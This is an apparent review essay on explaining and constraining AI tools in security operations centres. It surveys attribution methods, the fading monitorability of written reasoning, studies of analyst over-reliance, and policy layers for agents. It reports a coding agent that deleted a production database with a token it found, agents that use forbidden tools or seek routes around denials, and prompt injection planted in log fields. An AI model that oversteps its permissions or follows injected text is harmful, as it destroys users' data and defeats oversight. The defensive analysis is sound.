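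Later surveys are consistent with these findings. Bhusal and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods on log anomalies, malware and manipulated images. The methods differed widely in which features they marked as important, and those with access to the network's internals again did better than those that sample. Some methods scored well on numerical tests while giving high importance to irrelevant features. The security experts they interviewed found the explanations hard to use and often at odds with their own knowledge. In *SoK* (2022), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 in detail. Most of this work (58%) aimed to help people who use a model, but researchers had tested explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

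The newest comparisons show that a method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) covers four intrusion datasets and three types of classifier, and compares the feature rankings from 66 pairs of configurations per dataset. The average correlations were between 0.256 and 0.309, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Part of that disagreement is legitimate, because many of the pairs involve different classifiers, which may use different features. But on one dataset, the correlation between the LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network was −0.137.

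El-Mahmoud and colleagues also identify a cause. When a sampling method alters a network record at random, it can create one that could never occur, such as a record with an average packet size above the maximum. A model's scores on such records don't matter in practice, but they still affect the explanation. The paper proves that two models that agree on every valid record can still receive different explanations because they differ on invalid ones. A procedure that queries only valid records avoids this problem.

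The researchers then created variants of LIME that obey the rules of network traffic. In six of twelve settings, standard LIME had picked the same top features on every run. With the new variants, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575. In five of the twelve, the faithfulness measure changed sign, meaning that the features LIME ranked as important went from mattering more to the model to mattering less, or the reverse. The variants changed both the sampling and the repair of invalid records, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It still shows that an explanation can be perfectly repeatable because of how someone configured the tool.

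Other 2026 papers also report unstable explanations. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that, on network intrusion data, the top-ten features from two runs with different random seeds had an overlap of 0.419 for LIME, 0.532 for SHAP and 0.740 for LEMNA. The rival method it promotes scored 1.0, as did every other method without random sampling. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, notes that a slight change in the input can also change the explanation while hardly changing the prediction. A contract that asks for "SHAP values" therefore does little to ensure stable explanations.

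Explanations can also be manipulated. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes change a verdict while the explanation still looks normal, or change the explanation without changing the verdict. Someone who controls a model can also make it appear to rely on acceptable features when it does not. Warnecke and colleagues judged none of their six methods robust, but noted that the known attacks need access to parts of the system and are harder to apply to security data than to images. Bhusal and colleagues add that explanations can reveal parts of a model's training data, so it matters who sees them.

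### Reasons written by a language model

Language models write their reasons in sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of 135 weights. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Written reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes before it, and even then it may have little effect or leave out what did influence the verdict.

To test this, an evaluator has to change something and compare the results. For the workstation that contacted a supposed update service, the evaluator could run the case several times, add a note to the ticket that a senior analyst thinks the alert is harmless, and repeat the runs. If the model now recommends closing the alert much more often, and its reasons still mention only the update service, those reasons omit something that affected the outcome. The evaluator can also delete one of the stated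 reasons and check whether the verdict changes. Both tests need repeated runs because a single change of verdict could be due to chance. They measure only faithfulness, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about the domain.

Recent models are less likely to write out their complete reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring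 techniques could degrade as AI develops. A SOC therefore can't assume that a better model will give a fuller account of its reasoning, although these findings don't show that any particular triage rationale is false.

Some security researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an audit trail. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that a verdict without reasoning leaves nothing to audit, while long chains of thought are too slow and expensive for a SOC. Their system, AIDR, writes three to five short bullet points instead.

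To build the training data, the researchers had a language model write 10 to 15 steps explaining each alert's classification. They estimated each step's relevance from how much small changes to its internal representation would alter the probability of the correct label. An algorithm kept the steps with the most relevance per token until it reached a length limit. The researchers then trained models to write such shortened lists for new alerts, followed by a verdict.

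AIDR works well as a classifier. It graded the risk of 94.2% of test alerts correctly, compared with 90.1% for full chains of thought, and used 71% as many tokens. The average time per alert fell from 3.89 to 2.31 seconds. Part of the improvement came from using separate models for different kinds of threat. But the compressed bullet-point reasoning also seems to help, because accuracy fell to 89.1% when the researchers removed it.

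The case for "auditable" is much weaker. The experiments measured accuracy, speed, cost and robustness to damaged data, but not whether the bullet points were faithful or whether a reviewer could use them to find mistakes. The relevance scores came from the model that prepared the training data, not the one that handles live alerts. That model receives the whole alert along with its own bullet points, so it can reach a verdict from the alert whatever the bullets contain. A simple check would have been to delete or alter individual bullets and rerun the model to see whether its verdict changed.

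Compression could also remove information an auditor needs. A step recording that a log was unavailable might barely affect the label's probability, making it an early candidate for deletion, but a reviewer would want to know about it. Nearly 6% of AIDR's risk grades were wrong, and those alerts came with three to five bullet points, like the correctly graded ones.

### Reading the model's internal activity

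A third approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, instead of the text it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into text. One language model converts an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

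The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though its written output did not mention this. A rationale could not have revealed that, because the information was missing from the text. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. A SOC would also need independent confirmation before relying on a description of why a model dismissed an alert.

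According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

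Some researchers are less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the networks very hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this belief to flaws in early image models and weak tools. The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis.

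If Cammarata is right, explanations drawn from a model's internals could become far more faithful than any attribution or rationale, but they would still describe only the model. Even if an engineer could trace exactly how a network came to associate a domain name with a software update service, the trace would not show who registered the domain. Most SOCs could not produce such a trace for a model they reach only through a vendor's service, because they have no access to its activations.

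### Finding models that learned the wrong thing

The best argument for explanations is that they expose models that pass their tests for bad reasons. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool for this purpose. Trustee queries a model many times and trains a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the features) to give the same answers. It then cuts the tree down to the few branches that cover most cases, so that an expert can read it. Trustee works with the models people already have, though some researchers would prefer to use readable models from the start.

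One published neural network distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all its decisions with a tree of three questions, each about one byte near the start of a recording. The network had learned to recognise two file layouts from these bytes, which had nothing to do with VPNs. All the non-VPN recordings began with a header containing hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked it, so the same position held a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

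Another model, trained on a public dataset of staged attacks, identified every test example of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server reveal the contents of its memory. Trustee's report highlighted unusually large replies and long gaps between packets. The gaps occurred because the attacker in the staged attacks never closed the connection. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close it, the model detected none of them.

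A third system read 4,480 individual bits and missing-bit markers from packet headers and scored 0.999 out of 1 on the same dataset. Its tree relied heavily on a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The staged attacks came from a few known machines outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside it, so the system could identify the machine instead of the attack. On about 12 hours of real traffic from a university campus, it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the sampled port scans.

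Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed any of the three faults. Warnecke and colleagues used feature attribution to find similar faults. Their PDF detector gave weight to the number of letter-sized boxes in a document, and an Android detector counted a touchscreen requirement as evidence that an app was harmless. Other attributions were reassuring, such as the weight given to an app's permission to send text messages, which some Android malware uses to run up charges.

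The Trustee cases also show that an explanation can match a model almost perfectly on the original data and still fail to predict its behaviour on new data. When the researchers altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings, the tree implied that the network would misclassify every one. The network's accuracy did not change, because it could use other shortcuts. It fell to about the level of a coin toss only when they randomised the first 128 bytes. In the Heartbleed test, the new attacks still produced the large replies that the tree checked for first, so the tree should have flagged them, but the model did not.

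Jacobs and colleagues therefore needed both the explanation and the experiment. They used the tree to identify possible faults, then checked them with altered recordings, new attacks or campus traffic. The tool cannot recognise that a byte or a counter is irrelevant, so an expert had to do so. The researchers found faults or signs of them in all seven published models they examined, but they chose models they could reproduce and do not present them as typical. They also note that finding a shortcut proves a model untrustworthy, but that a model may still be untrustworthy if none is found.

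Nadeem and colleagues found that only 22.3% of the work they reviewed supported model designers, well under half the share aimed at users. That seems backwards, because the evidence is much stronger for debugging.

### From the model to one alert

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the wrong feature can remove the feature, retrain the model and measure the difference over thousands of cases with known answers. An analyst with one alert has no known answer to compare against, because the analyst's task is to find it.

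In the two-feature example, an exact attribution helps by identifying the facts behind the score of 0.95, so the analyst can check whether they are true. If the analyst looks up the process's signature and finds a valid one that the sensor failed to record, the correct score is 0.35. If both facts are true, the analyst still has to find out who controls the domain and what the process did next, and neither feature contains that information.

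An explanation can also give an analyst reason to set a verdict aside. If most of a score came from a counter that only identifies the sender's operating system, the score is poor evidence of an attack, although the traffic might still be one. A sensible-looking attribution is a weaker reason to accept a verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, as the in-house tool shows, and the analyst usually can't tell from the attribution whether it is faithful.

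The limited answer is enough for some purposes. If the threshold is 0.6, removing either feature would lower the score below it, to 0.35 or 0.15. If the system had locked a customer's account, roughly this kind of explanation could meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The bank would still need other evidence to establish whether the customer or a thief had logged in.

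## Whether explanations help analysts check an output

An analyst who receives a verdict with an explanation still has to decide whether to accept it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves this decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If this is right, how closely an explanation matches the model matters less to the analyst than whether it leads to something they can check.

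### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld consider a person who makes the final decision on a case after seeing an AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. The usual hope is that the pair will do better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. A person can improve by copying a more accurate AI, but to outperform that AI, they must reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. They therefore need a way to tell whether the AI's answer is right in the case at hand.

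The paper's main example is a maze. The AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding a path. Even an AI that is less accurate than the person can help, because the person then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path is wrong.

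For most decisions, an explanation does not give people enough to check the answer. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the classification. Those phrases praise the film, but the reviewer later calls it terrible. The highlights show what the model relied on, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong. A model can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may then reject the correct answer, or must work the case out from scratch. Some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, have no answer that anyone could check at the time.

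Faithfulness matters little here. If the AI found its path by luck and justified it afterwards, the drawing would misrepresent how the AI worked but would still show whether a path exists. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may well help with debugging.

An explanation can verify an answer only partly, or verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a faulty path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, in alert triage, a "malicious" verdict can point to a file or process for the analyst to inspect, but if a "benign" verdict rests on finding nothing suspicious, the analyst has to repeat the search to check it. A "benign" verdict is easy to check if it names a cause, such as a scheduled scan by the company's own scanner, which the analyst can confirm in the asset database.

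### Studies that report gains

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, a person working with an AI did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. One of these was on fraud detection, probably the closest task to security work. In three more, the pair outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The remaining five results were clear gains, and came from maze solving, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two multiple-choice tasks in which people could question the AI. Fok and Weld class all five as verifiable and the other 24 as not.

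The match is somewhat doubtful because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Written rationales appear in both groups, so the gains could be due to the tasks or to the chance to ask questions. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. Several studies found that explanations made people more accurate than recommendations alone did, though still less accurate than the AI. Fok and Weld suspect that the explanations in these studies merely persuaded people to copy an AI that was more accurate than they were, which would do harm wherever the AI was less accurate.

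*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports gains on security alerts. Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triage 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Shown with the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
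| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A typical counterfactual was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. This describes the model, but it also includes a fact that an analyst can look up, which may be why it helped. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report the AI's own accuracy, so these figures can't show whether people and AI did better together. Novices tended to over-trust the written rationales.

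### Over-reliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it had clickable sources. The details made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they increased over-reliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than the details did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

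People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. The questions were general, so the effects on security analysts could be larger or smaller.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own agent for triaging suspicious emails that employees report. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. One group worked without AI, a second saw the agent's verdict and could open its rationale, and a third received emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing the agent had set it. The agent made no mistakes on the sample, so Bono planted some. To create a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached reasons that fitted the content. For example, he gave a message impersonating Microsoft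 365 a rationale that would suit a genuine one.

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of these planted false negatives, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. The two groups did not differ significantly on planted false positives, at 54% and 48%. Analysts seem to have relied on their own judgement when the agent raised an alarm but deferred to it when it gave the all-clear, which is also harder to check. The trial can't isolate the effect of the rationale, because the analysts who saw it also saw the verdict.

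The analysts had reason to defer to the agent, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its all-clears were right. Analysts working alone correctly cleared only 65% of the harmless emails, while those with the agent cleared 86%. Each analyst's queue held 19 harmless emails and one planted false negative, so deference meant about four more correct clearances and 0.29 more missed attacks per analyst. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring gave an attack four times the weight of a harmless email, but many organisations would consider a successful phishing email far more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

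Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That policy accounts for around four-fifths of the productivity gain in the trial. But every planted false negative would get through under the policy, whereas the analysts who saw the agent's output caught 54% of them.

The trial's headline accuracy result is that, under this policy, analysts working with the agent scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, 77% higher than analysts alone. F1 combines the share of flagged emails that are attacks with the share of attacks that are flagged. But the agent made no errors on those emails and would have scored 1 by itself, so by Fok and Weld's standard the analysts added nothing to its accuracy.

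### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24, recruiting partly through participants' own contacts. Tier-1 analysts wanted explanations to give a short summary, the matching indicators and a next step, while tier-2 analysts wanted an account that linked related alerts into one incident. Tier-3 analysts, only four of whom were interviewed, wanted to see the model's internals and its uncertainty. Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions in live work. One manager wanted to know what a confidence percentage was based on before giving it any weight.

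Practitioners interviewed for *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) made the related complaint that analysis reports often don't record how the writer ruled out alternative explanations. They wanted a clear connection between evidence and reasoning, especially in reports that call an alert a false positive. Analysts in both studies mostly asked for information about the event and its surroundings, which also makes verification possible.

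However, preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. Analysts in a SOC learn this slowly, because they may never re-examine an alert they wrongly dismissed.

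Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They based it on what interviewees said about their trust, so the amount of explanation that analysts trust most may not be the amount that leads to the fewest mistakes. In a pilot of their own adaptive explanations, average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported workload fell by 18%. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64% with basic explanations. But a model can be confident and wrong, and the researchers don't report how often analysts triaged alerts correctly.

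### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Demands for explainable AI often assume that a human analyst could explain the same decision. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this assumption with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes in total for six cases built from real alerts that their SOC had handled weeks earlier, and they worked with their usual tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

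They were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The paper gives several figures for their explanations because it divides by different totals. Analysts gave a correct decision and a correct explanation 22 times, which is 31% of all 72 decisions and 37% of the 60 correct ones. The 39% in the abstract appears to be 22 out of the 57 correct decisions that came with any explanation. (The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23, which hardly changes the picture.)

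The gap between judging an alert correctly and explaining it correctly varied greatly between cases. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, mostly by finding the scanner in the asset database. Eleven recognised that some developer traffic was harmless, but only one could say why. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they had trouble finding it in the time available.

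The analysts may have made some correct decisions with little analysis, since four of the six cases were false alarms and calling every alert false would have scored 67%. The graders also rejected explanations that merely repeated the alert, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The scoring of one case is doubtful. The study counts an alert about Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alert because that machine should never have produced the traffic.

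The study had 12 participants from one SOC, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap. A buyer who requires an AI tool to state the correct cause of every alert is asking for something these analysts did in less than a third of their decisions. A tool that fell short of that standard could still be better than the current process. A fair comparison would give the tool and the analysts the same cases and score the verdict and the stated cause separately.

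It still seems reasonable to hold AI to a higher standard than analysts, provided that the extra demand is for evidence. A colleague can question an analyst about a doubtful decision, and one analyst's bad habit affects only that person's tickets, whereas a model can repeat its mistake on every similar alert. Analysts also sometimes leave the explanation blank, so the next reader at least knows to be careful, but a language model will nearly always supply one. A reviewer can test a claim about the network, such as "The source address belongs to our vulnerability scanner," whoever wrote it.

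### Evidence that analysts accepted

Banstola and colleagues spent fourteen months at a university SOC, where analysts could use the agent from 29 April 2026. For the first four weeks, the agent gave its lookup results only as text. Analysts used it on three tickets in that period, and one analyst repeated every query by hand. They used it on the other 105 tickets from 28 May, once the drafts included screenshots.

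The researchers measured how much of each draft analysts kept by comparing its words with those of the analyst's closing report. A report written from scratch still scored about 50%, because both texts described the same incident. The median score was 50.0% before the screenshots and 96.7% afterwards. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on about 90% of the later tickets. The earlier median comes from only three tickets, far too few for a baseline, so the comparison suggests that the screenshots mattered but doesn't measure their effect.

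Analysts also wanted evidence when they questioned the agent. One said they would need to see how it had reached its conclusion before relying on it further. But across all 108 tickets, analysts asked the agent for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. The interface already displayed the agent's reasoning steps, which may have reduced the need to ask for explanations.

Analysts kept the agent's text in 91% of tickets, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They removed the recommendation most often when the verdict was "uncertain" (24 of 40 drafts, compared with 10 of 30 when it was "malicious"). Drafts with a "benign" verdict recommended no action, so there was no recommendation to remove.

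On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty. This may often have been right, because none of the agent's tools held local knowledge such as the students' use of tunnels. But a later reviewer who reads only the closing report will see a firm conclusion and won't know that the agent had flagged uncertainty. The reviewer also can't check the local knowledge that settled the matter unless the analyst wrote it down.

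On seven tickets the agent's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six judgement calls. Five of the six were disagreements about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a signature for malicious traffic. More screenshots would not have resolved these disagreements, because the agent and the analyst had the same facts.

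Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much, citing the invented subdomain that an analyst caught. That is evidence of vigilance on one ticket, but not of how many inventions nobody noticed, and the study had no independent measure of accuracy. Analysts filed the draft's text unchanged on 35 tickets, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the analysts had stopped checking. By the final weeks, one analyst would no longer work a ticket without the agent.

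Other features of the study probably favoured the agent. Analysts chose which tickets to give it, managers allowed only experienced staff to use it, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers had also built the agent. They estimate that it saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

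### Making outputs easier to check

These studies most directly support showing the source record beside each claim. Software outside the model should capture the record, as the university's tools did, and include the query, the time and the result, even if the result was empty. Empty results are especially important for a "benign" verdict because they help the analyst see where the agent looked and what it never searched. The interface can show the deciding facts first and keep the rest a click away, which would suit the tier-1 analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' interviews.

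A source record proves only that a lookup returned a certain result. When the university's agent wrongly reported that a malware sample was on a Windows machine, it had looked up a real sample on a reputation service, so an authentic screenshot of that page could have appeared beside the false claim. Each record should therefore appear next to the specific statement it is meant to support, so that the analyst can check whether the statement follows from the record.

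Analysts also need to see which text the model wrote, so that they don't mistake an invented subdomain for a lookup result. An interface could display values copied from tool results differently from the model's own sentences, and software can search for or re-run the queries that produced those values. The marking and any uncertainty the model stated should remain when an analyst pastes the draft into a ticket. An analyst who overrules that uncertainty could add a sentence explaining why.

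Checking must also stay cheaper than redoing the work. Suppose an investigation takes W minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes c minutes, and a share p of its outputs pass the check. If the analyst starts again whenever an output fails, the average time per alert is:

c + (1 − p)W

This is less than W only if c < pW. For a 15-minute investigation and outputs that pass 80% of the time, a check has to take less than 12 minutes to save any time. If only half pass, the limit is 7.5 minutes. Analysts under time pressure may skip a slow check, which brings c close to zero and makes the tool look very efficient while its errors go through. A human approval step offers little protection when nobody can check the outputs quickly, so the SOC needs to limit what those outputs can do.

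## Constraining what a model can say and do

A SOC can constrain the wording of a verdict, the tools an agent can call, or the number of machines the agent can disconnect in an hour.

### Restricting the text

A ticketing system can't act on a paragraph of prose, so many AI tools have to return a verdict in a fixed form. Constrained decoding guarantees the form. Before the software draws each token, it consults a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted outputs. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

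q(i) = p(i) / α for each allowed token i

Here p(i) is the model's original probability for the token and α is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the "feasible mass". The grammar changes very little when α is close to 1, but when α is small, the software is choosing among tokens that the model was unlikely to produce.

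Suppose each label is one token, and a model that has read an alert gives "benign" a probability of 0.30, "malicious" 0.20 and all other continuations 0.50. With a grammar that allows only the two labels, α is 0.50, so "benign" rises to 0.60 and "malicious" to 0.40. These new probabilities suggest a mild preference for "benign" but don't show that half of the original probability was on other continuations. Those could have been statements of uncertainty, such as "cannot tell from these logs", or just harmless openings, such as "Based on the alert".

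The grammar therefore needs an "insufficient evidence" option. If that answer held 0.35 out of the other 0.50 in probability, allowing it would give about 0.35 for "benign", 0.24 for "malicious" and 0.41 for "insufficient evidence". The most likely output would then send the alert to an analyst. A model may still use the option too rarely, which a grammar can't fix.

Researchers disagree about whether forced formats make answers less accurate. Reddy and colleagues argue that they do, because every forced bracket or quotation mark pushes the model towards text it would rarely write. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON, a common data format. It returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It answered correctly when it wrote a draft in free text before filling in the JSON. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, drafting first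 raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the reported losses to unfair comparisons, in which the constrained and unconstrained models received different prompts or had to use different formats. In their tests of eleven open models with the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. They also prove that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, the constraint can't lower the probability of a right answer that the grammar allows, because the software divides that probability by a number no greater than 1.

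The proof is less reassuring for triage than it sounds. If the alert in the example is a real attack, the two-label grammar doubles the chance of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.40, but it also doubles the chance of a false "benign" from 0.30 to 0.60. On a mathematics test, a missing answer and a wrong one score the same. In a SOC, a missing verdict can go to an analyst, while a false "benign" may close the alert. The proof's condition also fails if the right answer is "insufficient evidence" and the grammar leaves it out.

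Both papers suggest letting the model reason in free text and applying the grammar only to the final answer. Neither paper tested this on security alerts, and both used fairly small models. Constrained decoding can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that it made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to respond on a set of mathematics problems.

A grammar can also restrict the facts in a report. For example, software could list every domain in the alert and the lookup results, and allow only those domains in the "indicators" field. The university agent then could not have put its invented subdomain in that field. It could still have picked an irrelevant domain from the list, or put the invented subdomain in a free-text field.

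### Instructions and permissions

A language model produces only text, and other software carries out any action the text requests. The safest arrangement is to give the model a short list of functions instead of a command line. A log search function might take a machine name and a time range, and ordinary code would check that the machine exists and the range is under a week before running the search. The university agent worked this way, with read-only functions. Even read-only access has some risk, since a query to an outside reputation service can reveal what the SOC is investigating.

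Some designers put such limits in the prompt instead. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured the difference with 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

| Model | Forbidden tool used, no guidance | Prompt lists the allowed tools | Proxy removes forbidden tools |
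|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy is a program between the model and the tools. It hides forbidden tools from the model and checks each call in case the model names one anyway. Its zeros follow from this design, so they would hold for any model if the proxy and its list of roles are sound. The other figures probably overstate the problem, because the test required the models to call some tool every time. None of these models is among the strongest now available. A newer one might follow the prompt more reliably, but a SOC would have to measure that for each new model.

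The same difference appeared outside a laboratory on 24 April 2026, when PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it in a single call to the hosting company, Railway. The call deleted the production database in nine seconds.

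The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. The deletion did not go through git, so the instruction could have prevented it only if the model had applied the rule beyond its literal wording. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also permitted deleting volumes. Whether Railway carried out the deletion depended on that permission, and the instruction could only make the model less likely to request it. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

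Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane had to restore from a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered all the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to the interface the agent had used.

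A token limited to domains would have prevented this deletion, and the delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither safeguard depends on how the model reasons. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed in detail the rules it had broken, but this explanation did not help recover the data.

An agent's credentials should therefore cover only its current task and expire soon afterwards. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks the agent, the request and the session, then issues a token for the approved capability. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. The agent also must not be able to access broader credentials. A narrow token would not have helped with the PocketOS agent while it could still read a powerful one from a file.

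### The policy layer

A policy layer decides on each request as it arrives. *Agentao* (2026) defines the decision as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, with three possible results: allow, deny, or prompt a person. It applies absolute prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override a prohibition.

If an agent asks to isolate workstation-17 from the network, the policy layer might check that the machine is not on a list of critical servers, that the agent has isolated fewer than five machines in the past hour, and that an open ticket names workstation-17. The policy layer does not use the model's rationale. If it did, a mistaken model could get its action authorised by writing a convincing reason. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine also argues for keeping authorisation separate from the model's reasoning, and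 adds that the policy layer should record each decision.

Rules about single calls miss harmful combinations. An agent may have permission to export a staff list and to email a supplier, but emailing the list to the supplier would be a data leak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this problem. AgentCap's policy engine refuses certain combinations within a session, which requires the policy layer to keep a history of the agent's earlier actions.

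An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents doing more than asked inside the permitted workspace. The paper also notes that agents look for another route when someone denies their request. A sensible policy would stop the run after a few denials and alert an analyst.

### Keeping attackers' text from steering actions

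A SOC agent constantly reads text that attackers wrote. An attacker trying to log in can type anything as the username, and the server will copy it into the log. The attacker could use this to tell any AI system reading the log that the alert is part of an authorised test. In a prompt injection, a model follows text like this as an instruction instead of treating it as data. Filters catch some injections, but attackers can reword them.

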